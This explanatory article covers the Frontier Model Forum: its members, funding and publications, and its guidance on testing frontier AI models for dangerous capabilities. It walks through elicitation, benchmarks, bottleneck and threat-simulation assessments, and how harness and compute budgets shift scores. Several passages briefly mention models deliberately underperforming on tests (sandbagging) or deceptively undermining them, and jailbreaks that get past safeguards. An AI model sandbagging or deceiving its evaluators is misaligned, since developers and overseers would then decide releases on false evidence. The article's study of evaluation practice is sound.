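# The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on capability assessment and what its members share

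## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what is a capability assessment?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation through which some of the largest AI developers work together on the safety and security of their most capable models. It publishes guidance on testing such models for dangerous abilities and runs a private channel for its members to share information about threats.

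Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. All four build large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the industry calls the most capable of these at any given time "frontier" models. The founders invited other companies to join from the outset, as Campus Technology reported in *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined together in May 2024, as the Forum announced on its website.

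### Members, governance and money

It is slightly less clear than it was whether all six companies are still members. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named all six in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which he gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, and six is the last number the Forum has given. In autumn 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. The Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta has left, because the announcement doesn't list the members or mention a departure, and a company can have many reasons for not supplying a quotation.

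The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to facilitate information sharing among government, academia, civil society and industry. The Forum is mainly concerned with large-scale harm, above all from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It divides its work into four streams: biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems, and the safety frameworks described below.

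A company that wants to join must meet three criteria, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page:

- It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or to deploy them at scale.
- It must have a track record on safety. In practice this means public guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, internal reviews that can delay or suspend a model's release, and support for outside research.
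- It must commit to taking part in the Forum's work and to funding it for at least three years.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A developer somewhat less than a year behind the leaders can therefore still qualify. The Forum says it chose this broad definition on purpose, to include more organisations that could contribute.

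The Forum is a 501(c)(6) under US tax law, the category for business leagues and trade associations rather than charities. Its members fund it through fees. It has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. The Forum does respond to requests for comment from US government bodies, and it filed five responses between September 2024 and March 2026.

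Meserole runs the organisation under a board of representatives from the member firms. The six people the Forum lists in its annual report mostly hold posts in policy, public affairs or governance. Anthropic's representative is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's is its head of national security policy, and Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer. Amazon's has a broader title, as a director for AI and machine learning at its cloud business. None of the titles suggests a job running model tests, but they don't show who writes the guidance. The biology stream, for example, held bi-monthly meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies, and the Forum says those meetings informed three of its briefs.

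The Forum has a small budget, with operating revenue of 2 million dollars in the 2024 financial year and 3 million in 2025. Programmes took between 55 and 61 per cent of spending over the two years. Money for outside research comes separately from the 12-million-dollar AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropies set up in late 2023. The Forum took over managing the fund after the original manager announced in June 2025 that it was closing. An organisation of this size cannot do much testing of its own. The Forum says it draws on its member firms' expertise for technical substance, so how much it can publish depends heavily on how much those firms allow.

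### What a capability assessment is

A frontier capability assessment determines whether a model has capabilities that could raise risks to public safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the main public report on the subject, lists three typical targets: helping to develop and deliver weapons of mass destruction, automating sophisticated cyberattacks, and doing AI research and development autonomously. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control of it.

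A capability assessment starts with threat modelling. A developer and outside specialists write scenarios for how a given harm could come about, usually based on historical cases and a projection of what models will soon be able to do. The scenarios determine which evaluations to run. An evaluation is a single structured test, such as a set of biology questions with known answers. Analysts then combine the scores with expert judgement to reach a conclusion about risk. The assessment is this whole process, and test scores are only one input to it.

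Evaluations differ in how much effort they take and how much they can prove. A computer can mark a question set quickly, but being able to answer biology questions is not the same as being able to make a pathogen. Two slower methods test for dangerous capabilities more directly. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for dangerous behaviour. In an uplift study, researchers run a controlled trial to compare the success rates of people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who attempt it without.

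### Elicitation, with a harmless example

All these tests share the difficulty that a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to get a good performance out of it.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can fix broken computer programs. In this invented example, testers give it 100 broken programs, each with an automatic check that only a correct fix will pass. In the first round, the model must read the code and write its fix in one attempt, and it succeeds on 20. In the second round, the same model can run each program, read the error messages and try up to five times, and it succeeds on 75.

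Repetition alone could explain much of the jump. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misreads a bug once is likely to misread it again, so the gain from repetition would be lower and the tools would account for more of the improvement. Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to identify the successful ones, which the automatic check provides here.

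Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a test. Testers can write better prompts, supply tools, train the model further on the kind of task being tested, or allow it more computing time. The software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts is called scaffolding, or a harness. Under-elicitation means that a model's result is below what it could do because the testers did too little of this work, as with the score of 20.

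Some of these steps matter more for dangerous subjects than for broken programs. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses to answer a question about toxins scores the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer, so testers have to tell the two apart. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular kinds of task.

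Too little elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In a safety test, underestimating a model is the more dangerous error, because people who want to misuse it can spend weeks on prompts and tools that the testers never tried. A reader who sees only the final score, without a description of the elicitation, cannot tell whether a low score is due to a weak model or inadequate testing.

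### How a finding becomes a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for how capability findings affect safeguards and decisions about development and release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) summarizes the usual parts, which follow the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that AI companies made in 2024. The developer identifies the main risks and sets a capability threshold for each. A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the framework requires more safeguards or further assessment. The developer then assesses whether a model has reached the threshold. If the model has, and could enable serious harm as it stands, the developer adds safeguards.

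If the threshold in the example of the broken programs were half the tasks, the developer would record after the first round that the model is below it and release the model with no extra protection. After the second round, the developer would have to add safeguards before releasing it. It would have followed its own rules both times, and the outcomes would differ because the testers put in more work in the second round.

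Real thresholds are harder to apply than this one because developers write them in words. A typical one is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. No test measures that directly, so someone has to judge whether the scores, red-team reports and trial results together show that a model has this ability. This is why the Forum describes assessments as informing decisions. Frameworks differ on what happens once a model crosses a threshold. Some list safeguards or security measures that the developer must then put in place, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are working.

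All six members have published a framework. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google has the Frontier Safety Framework. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have equivalents under similar names.

### Two outlets

The Forum shares information in two ways, which Meserole described in a footnote to his testimony. It publishes material on capabilities, risks and safety practices on its website, and it has a private channel for information about frontier capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. The channel is based on an information-sharing agreement that all the members signed in March 2025 but whose text is not public.

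Most of the Frontier Model Forum's public guidance is published as short issue briefs or as longer technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. By 31 July 2026, its *Publications* page listed eighteen briefs and five reports. The Forum does not publish everything its working groups discuss. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* says that materials on safety frameworks are published after "careful review to ensure they contribute constructively" to safety practice, but does not say who reviews them or what would fail the review.

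These are the publications that bear most on capability assessment and on sharing among members:

| Date | Publication | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | *What is Red Teaming?* | Issue brief |
| 31 July 2024 | *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| 8 November 2024 | *Components of Safety Frameworks* | Issue brief |
| 20 December 2024 | Two taxonomies of safety evaluations, one general and one for biology | Issue briefs |
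| 7 February 2025 | *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* | Issue brief |
| 18 March 2025 | *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief |
| 28 March 2025 | Announcement of the information-sharing agreement | News |
| 22 April 2025 | *Frontier Capability Assessments* | Technical report |
| 12 May 2025 | *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* | Issue brief |
| 18 June 2025 | *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* | Technical report |
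| 4 August 2025 | *Third-Party Assessments* | Technical report |
| 13 February 2026 | *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* | Technical report |
| 16 February 2026 | Progress update on the private channel | News |
| 12 May 2026 | Brief on how sharing information differs from reporting an incident | Issue brief |
| 7 July 2026 | *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* | Issue brief |
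| 31 July 2026 | *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* | Issue brief |
| Autumn 2026 | Jailbreak Rating Framework, version 1.0 | Framework, open for comment until 21 December 2026 |

### Why is the public guidance so general?

The Forum presents its main report on assessments as a field-wide perspective and a snapshot of current practice, and says it does not describe any single organisation's methodology. The report lists kinds of test and points to watch, and leaves developers to adapt them. The Forum's member firms run these tests on their own models, so they must know much more about them than the report includes.

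There are three possible explanations. The first is antitrust caution. The members compete with each other, and competitors who exchange business information can break the law if the exchange harms competition, so their lawyers may prefer documents that reveal nothing about any one firm. The second is fear of information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. For example, a precise account of how to test a model for help with a biological weapon might itself help someone build one. The third is competitive secrecy. For example, elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's best performance on a test, can also make a better product, so a company that has paid to develop them has little reason to share them with its rivals.

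Each of the three would make the guidance vague in different places. Fear of information hazards should make it vaguest on biology and weapons and more detailed on harmless subjects. Secrecy should make it vaguest on methods with commercial value, even if they are safe to describe. Antitrust caution should make it vague wherever a document might disclose one member's plans or practices to another, and less so where the members have legal protection to talk. More than one of these may affect the same document, and the Forum has not published its drafting history, so the evidence for each has to come from the reasons the Forum gives and from where its publications are and aren't detailed.

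## What does the Forum's public guidance tell evaluators to do?

The Forum published its main report on capability assessment on 22 April 2025, after three shorter briefs on testing in 2024. The briefs cover the kinds of test that exist and how to run them sensibly. The report also covers what a developer can conclude from the results.

### The briefs of 2024

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the member firms. The Forum warned that the measurement of AI safety was still immature, with little scientific consensus. Its first recommendation is to consult subject specialists at every stage, because a test based on a mistaken picture of a risk will measure the wrong thing. Where scientists disagree about a risk, evaluators should seek a range of views, including on the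 baseline for comparison.

The Forum asks evaluators to consider marginal risk, the danger that a system adds to what people can already do without it, so they need a baseline for comparison. A chatbot that repeats instructions for making an explosive adds little danger if a web search turns up the same instructions. Absolute risk is sometimes the better measure, for example when evaluators want to know whether a system shows harmful bias at all.

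The brief also advises evaluators on how to run tests. They should put each task to the model in several ways, because small changes in wording can alter its answers a great deal. They should test the whole product as well as the bare model, since added safeguards change how the model behaves, and they should test under both ordinary use and deliberate attack. When deciding how much of a test to disclose, they should weigh openness against information hazards.

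Two taxonomies followed on 20 December 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts tests by method (benchmarks, red teaming and controlled trials) and by objective. A maximal capability evaluation tests the limit of what a model can do, usually after the developer trains it to follow instructions and before adding safety guardrails. A safeguard evaluation measures what harm remains possible with the guardrails in place, and the Forum advises developers to repeat it when they change the training data, the safeguards or the model's tools. The Forum lists uplift studies as a third objective.

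The Forum also limits what testers should count as maximal capability. It advises them to have a specific adversary in mind, such as someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but has little data or computing power for further training. They need not assume an attacker with unlimited resources. At the end of the brief, the Forum said it aimed to publish another soon on the depth and frequency of testing. No brief with that title is on its publications list, and the closest guidance is the timing advice in the April 2025 report.

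The other taxonomy covers biology alone. The Frontier Model Forum applies the same three methods to four domains: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and automation of laboratory or design processes. It divides hazardous knowledge into six stages, from having an idea to amplifying the effects of an attack. An appendix lists 18 public documents that describe or mention biological safety tests. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red teaming and six used a controlled study, with some using more than one. Half of the 18 came from Forum members: four from OpenAI, two each from Google DeepMind and Meta, and one from Anthropic. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that developers were relying mostly on benchmarks, the least resource-intensive and least direct of the three methods.

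### The April 2025 report

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* is organised around whether a model that fails a test is safe, which a taxonomy of tests does not settle. It describes three ways of arguing from test results to a conclusion about risk: relative capability assessment, bottleneck assessment and threat simulation assessment. It leaves out tests of safeguards, monitoring after release and third-party assessments, some of which the Forum has covered in later reports.

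The developer practices in the report are mainly those of the Forum's members, but the report doesn't describe any single organisation's method, so readers can't tell which of the six firms follow a given practice, or how many do. Most of the tests that the Forum attributes to a named developer come from material the developer had already published, such as the system cards for OpenAI's Deep Research and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Forum also says that other methods may be equally valid if they rigorously link evidence to conclusions about safety.

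### Relative capability assessment

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. The new model can pass in two ways. It can be broadly less capable than a model the developer judged safe without safeguards. Or it can be about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe, provided the developer applies similar safeguards again.

The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are standard tests with comparable scores. The Frontier Model Forum looks for three qualities in a benchmark. Scores should correlate with broader ability, so that a developer can infer something about dangerous subjects without testing all of them. The benchmark should still separate stronger models from weaker ones, which it stops doing once it is saturated and the best models all score near the maximum. And results should not depend on the phrasing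 of a question. These are the benchmarks the Forum named as common in April 2025:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | Practical tasks in biology research |
| WMDP | Knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| SWE-bench | Fixing real problems in software projects |
| MMLU | General knowledge across many subjects |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search |
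| PubMedQA | Questions about biomedical research |

The Forum's guidance also includes perplexity, which developers can measure during training. Language models work by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* positions in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Before developers can properly test a model, a fall in its perplexity on biology papers suggests that its knowledge of biology is improving.

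To compare two models fairly, testers should use the same prompting techniques on both, compare them at similar stages of development and repeat the runs. They should check that the test questions haven't leaked into the training data. They also need to find out why a score is low, since a model may refuse to answer or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Some changes to a model don't show up in its benchmark scores. The Forum says a new model that can interpret images in a way that would help someone at a laboratory bench could warrant thorough assessment, even if its benchmark results are below the frontier. Longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) might need no extra testing, despite its commercial value, if it doesn't expand what an attacker could do. Subject experts have to make these judgements.

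A negative result here means that the new model is no more dangerous than the reference model, so if a developer under-tested the reference model, the error carries over to every model it clears by comparison. The Forum doesn't include this among the limits it lists, though it advises more caution as models get close to a threshold. Far from the threshold, a modest improvement over the reference model may be acceptable, because the new model would still be well short of the threshold even if the measurement were far off, but close to it, a small gain on a benchmark could reflect a meaningful increase in danger. Many developers may also decide in advance that a certain size of improvement, or a certain period of time, will trigger deeper testing however far the model is from the threshold.

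The Forum lists serious limits of benchmarks. Benchmark results relate only indirectly to real harm. For example, cybersecurity tests often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find hidden text. These exercises cover only part of a real attack. Few people check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Developers also run and score the same benchmark differently, so one firm's results may not be comparable with another's.

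Saturation has become a bigger problem since the report appeared, most clearly for SWE-bench among the named benchmarks. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still cited SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset, as an example of a benchmark that companies might map to cyber threats. Ten days later OpenAI said that the subset was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty checks that reject correct answers. Because leaked problems raise scores and faulty checks lower them, a comparison between two models on this test could be wrong in either direction.

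The evidence on the science benchmarks is less direct. In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that some systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Systems probably also score near the maximum on question sets such as GPQA and MMLU, although the article gives no scores for them. The Forum expected this and advised developers to switch to harder tests as the old ones become too easy. It has not published a newer list of general benchmarks.

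### Bottleneck assessment

A new model that is clearly stronger than every reference model can't pass by comparison. The developer then has to ask whether the extra ability could help people overcome a bottleneck, a missing skill or piece of knowledge that experts think currently stops them from causing severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of practical laboratory skill. If novices can't make biological weapons because they lack that skill, the assessment tests whether the model can help them carry out laboratory procedures.

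Experts identify the bottlenecks from past cases, and testers choose tests to fit the threat, since helping someone build a weapon requires different abilities from helping someone steal one. Testers then combine benchmarks, red teaming and sometimes controlled trials, and set the difficulty by comparison with people of known skill. The Forum's examples include virology troubleshooting questions with images, for which OpenAI used the performance of medical professionals as a comparison, and tests of whether a model can help an attacker evade detection. For autonomous research, the Forum cites RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR that scores models against human experts. Testers should try to elicit as much from a model as a realistic adversary could.

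A negative result means that at least one bottleneck would remain even if the developer shared the model widely. The Forum suggests human expert performance as a natural threshold. If a novice with the model's help still does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, testers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck holds. This assumes, as the Forum states, that only near-expert ability is dangerous. Where there is little direct evidence, specialists may supply a judgement with a safety margin.

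Expert performance is becoming harder to use as a threshold. The results Computer Weekly reported mean that some models already score above experts on knowledge tests without a human partner. The developer of such a model can no longer rule out risk by showing that it knows less than a specialist, and must rely on practical obstacles instead. The AI Security Institute also reported that models were making higher-level laboratory expertise accessible to laypeople, so those obstacles may be weakening too.

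The argument depends on the experts having picked the right step to test. If nobody can cause the harm without that step, or replace it with another, one failed test is enough to show that the model doesn't enable the harm. If people can get past the step in some other way, the failed test shows much less. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test of generating ideas for new biological threats but may still help in ways that nobody tested.

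A negative result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because the model might pass the same test with tools released later. Testers also usually examine one model at a time, but someone could combine a model that is good at ideas and weak on implementation with one that has the opposite strengths, and get past obstacles that neither removes alone. The Forum doesn't suggest a way to test for this.

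### Threat simulation assessment

A threat simulation has people or AI agents work through a large part of a realistic scenario from start to finish. It doesn't depend on experts having identified the right bottleneck, because it measures whether the model helps with the sequence as a whole. In the Frontier Model Forum's example with people, biology novices attempt technical tasks relevant to engineering a pathogen, some with an AI model and some with only standard online resources. In its example with an AI agent, a model tries, without human guidance, to find and exploit new vulnerabilities in a software test environment.

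The Forum calls its advice on measurement "early candidate practices" because developers have less experience with these studies than with benchmarks. It asks for control groups, large enough samples, random assignment, and blinding where appropriate, meaning that participants or graders don't know who had the model. The test should use isolated computer environments and safe stand-ins for harmful tasks. The Forum notes that the line between these studies and bottleneck assessments isn't always precise. A study of novices doing laboratory work could count as either.

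A result can be negative in two ways. The model may do well on narrow tests but be ineffective in a realistic setting, or it may help so little that the implied increase in risk is small.

The Forum says developers should interpret negative results cautiously. A slightly different scenario, or more participants, might reveal a capability that statistical noise had hidden. If 30 novices try a task with a model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.905^30 is about 0.05. That is a high upper limit for a task whose real counterpart could kill many people.

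These studies may also overstate how much a model would help a real attacker, because a rigorous trial gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which the attacker would have to find. Law and safety also prevent testers from running the dangerous version of the task, so they use a stand-in, and no one knows exactly how performance on it carries over to the real task. The Forum still considers these studies the most direct measure of risk widely available.

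They are also extremely resource intensive, and the Forum doubts that developers could run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general, then applying the finding to representative models. This loses some of the method's main advantage, because the conclusion about a particular model then depends on comparing it with the models in the study.

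### One model from early screening to a decision

In principle, the three types of assessment form a sequence. A relative assessment can usually clear a model below the frontier. Models that it can't clear get a bottleneck assessment, and models that get past every identified bottleneck get a threat simulation. Suppose a developer judged Model A safe, released it without special safeguards, and is now planning a successor, Model B. All figures in this example are invented.

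The developer first decides whether B needs an assessment. Some developers set a minimum amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, and exempt models below it unless they are specialised, for example on biological sequence data. They also consider whether the model will be a flagship, whether its design is significantly better and what kinds of input it can handle. B is a large flagship model, so it needs an assessment. A team that expected B to go well beyond the current frontier might also work through possible threats before training starts, and recommend closer monitoring or changes to the training data.

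During training, the team watches leading indicators, easy-to-run measurements that can give early warning of a jump in capability. It records B's perplexity on biology papers and score on a sample of benchmark questions, and compares the trend with earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers have begun to build dashboards for this, though it isn't established practice. Some also use tasks with partial credit, which can show progress before a model can complete a whole task. If B's biology score rises much faster than A's did, the team should investigate at once. If it confirms a concerning capability, the developer may tighten security for the rest of the training. An unexpectedly low score deserves attention too, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately.

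Once B is ready, the team runs a relative assessment, which can take only days because the tests are mostly automatic. Both models score 92 per cent on a general knowledge benchmark, but the benchmark is saturated, so these scores are weak evidence of how their abilities differ. On practical biology tasks, B scores 71 and A scores 58. The developer had decided beforehand that any rise of more than five points would trigger deeper testing, so B goes on to a bottleneck assessment.

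According to the Forum, bottleneck assessments for models near a threshold take a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, and longer if early findings require more expert consultation. Biologists advising the developer have identified two obstacles for novices: choosing a workable laboratory method and troubleshooting failed experiments. Experts score 60 on the test of each skill. Novices using B score 63 on method and 56 on troubleshooting, with a margin of error of six points. If they had scored 30 on troubleshooting, the developer could have stopped there and concluded that an important obstacle remained. With a score of 56, it can't be confident that either obstacle remains.

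The developer therefore commissions a threat simulation, for which the Forum gives no typical duration. Sixty novices attempt a harmless procedure that shares many steps with a dangerous one. A randomly chosen half use B, and the other half have only the internet. Nine of the 30 with B succeed, against three of the 30 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/30 + 0.1 × 0.9/30) = 0.1, or 10 points. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 39.6 points.

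Turning that into an estimate of risk takes more information. The Forum mentions the number of potential attackers, the likelihood that they would pursue a harmful goal and their chance of success in real conditions, but it doesn't give a formula. The simplest formula would be *N* × *q* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀), where *N* is the number of people who could try, *q* is the share who would, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are their real chances of success with and without the model. In this example, the two ends of the trial's interval for *p*₁ − *p*₀ differ by a factor of about 100, and uncertainty about *N* and *q* would add to that. The Forum acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to make these estimates and that any method involves significant judgement.

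The developer now has to decide whether B has crossed a threshold, and the guidance gives little help with this. The Forum says that the report does not provide detailed guidance on determining when capabilities become concerning enough to need more safeguards. In its February 2026 cyber report, the Forum still listed as an open question how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two developers with B's results could reach different decisions and both say they had followed the guidance.

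If this developer decides to be cautious, it could limit access to essential staff until safeguards are working, then release B in stages. It could also add the safeguards before the tests are finished. Some developers may choose safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and keep testing during a limited release, which saves time but depends on having guessed the range of results correctly.

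Assessments don't always follow this order. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests often run in parallel or repeat, and that a developer may run an uplift study early to check whether the experts chose the right bottlenecks.

### When in development to test

The example assumes the risk is misuse by novices, so the developer can do most of its testing near the end. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that people with few resources usually can't do much harm with a model until it is widely available. It names three kinds of capability that could be dangerous earlier. A model that acts autonomously might do something unexpected inside the developer's own systems, and a deceptive one might undermine the tests. Capabilities especially useful to sophisticated attackers are a risk as soon as someone could steal the weights.

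Larger jumps in capability also call for earlier testing. A developer that can quickly change or withdraw a deployment can gather evidence after release, though this helps mainly with harms that build up gradually.

This part of the guidance has become more important. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* reported that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. The Forum had identified the main routes for such risks 18 months earlier. But its method for catching them depends on leading indicators, and the Forum says that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capability. It adds that assessing a model in mid-training poses technical problems that need more research.

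### Who runs the tests and who decides

Most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some may also appoint reviewers to challenge the methods and conclusions, or bring in outside specialists for complex cases. Developers may separate the people who run the tests from the person who makes the final decision, so that project pressures don't fall directly on technical staff. The decision-maker typically has the authority to stop a release or further training, and formally accepts any remaining risk.

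These arrangements protect testers from the product team, but both groups still work for the same company. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed in September 2026 by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, asks for stricter separation. It calls on all frontier companies to host evaluators from outside organisations that the companies neither own nor govern, and that keep full editorial control over what they publish. The evaluators could not accept payment that depends on their findings. The April report leaves out outside testing as a matter of scope, since the Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments covers it.

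Independent evaluators would face many of the same technical problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on evaluation, said that moving from single models to systems and then to groups of agents introduces many more sources of variation. The Forum's worry about people combining several models is a version of this problem.

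The Forum is also unsure whether developers should preregister their tests, which means writing down the research questions, test procedures, scoring rules and statistical analysis before testing begins. Preregistration makes it harder for testers to search the results for a finding they want, or to change the criteria after seeing the scores. The Forum accepts these benefits but says preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in a new experiment only while running it.

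The objection is partly right, because a team that finds a broken test halfway through should fix it. But a preregistered plan can allow changes. The team could record what it changed and why, and report the original analysis alongside the new one, as researchers in other fields do. The Forum doesn't discuss this option, which matters most when a developer is testing its own product and changing the criteria late could be worth a great deal of money.

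### What developers "may" do

The Forum's wording became less directive as its guidance got longer. In its July 2024 brief, the Forum introduced each group of practices with "We recommend" and told evaluators what they should do. The April 2025 report mostly describes what developers do or could do. It uses "may" about 80 times, about 30 of them to describe what developers may do, and "should" about half a dozen times.

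The total exaggerates the difference a little, because some uses of "may" express uncertainty, as in the warning that a model may still pose risks after a negative result. Most of those about developers give permission. In the introductions to all five sections on methods, timing and organisation, the Frontier Model Forum states that developers may adapt the approaches to their own circumstances. It also writes that "some developers may also at times choose" to preregister, which leaves open whether any member ever has.

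The report's few firm statements are mainly about interpreting results. Developers should connect what they observe to specific threats, explain how the evidence supports their conclusions, and treat negative results and forecasts of future capability with caution. An outsider would find it hard to use the rest as a standard, because a developer could skip preregistration, methodology reviewers, outside specialists and real-time indicators without contradicting the report.

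In its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum describes the work in stronger terms, calling the series that began with *Frontier Capability Assessments* "the most comprehensive and in-depth resource to date" on putting frontier AI risk management into practice. By September 2026, the Forum had not listed a revised edition of *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which dates from April 2025.

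## Does the guidance say enough to reproduce a capability test?

A test is reproducible if two teams, working separately with the same model and the same written instructions, get results close enough to support the same decision. The April 2025 report leaves many choices to the developer, and on some tests those choices greatly affect the results.

### How far the set-up moves a score

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a clear example, though it isn't a safety test. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

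The Standard harness is simple and the same for every company's model. It gives the model all the information needed to play, but the model must decide what to keep in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction) so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

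The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. ARC Prize ran every setting on both harnesses, which allows a fairer comparison. At maximum effort, the model scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the one with OpenAI's features. At high effort, it scored 54.8 and 99.9 per cent. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's features. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about 19,000 dollars compared with about 26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

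ARC Prize publishes both results because it wants to know how models compare under identical conditions and how well each one does with the features its provider built for it. Safety evaluators usually need the second result, because people who misuse a model may well have those features too. Readers who don't know which harness produced a score can easily misread it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 per cent spread alongside the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

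Cybersecurity tests, which do inform safety decisions, can be just as sensitive. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, which has its own private cyber evaluations, gave models much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8 per cent of AISI's tasks. A team that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

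AISI notes that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it can't fully separate the effect of the scaffolding from that of the model. But the direction of the effect is clear, and it can be large enough to change whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. If a safety framework set its threshold at one working day of expert effort, the same model would be well below it on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger.

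The benefit of more computing varies by benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use with scores at much larger ones. It covers six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task per condition, plus two sets of cyber results that AISI already had. On FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics problems, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, plus or minus 11. On HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning, an increase from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points.

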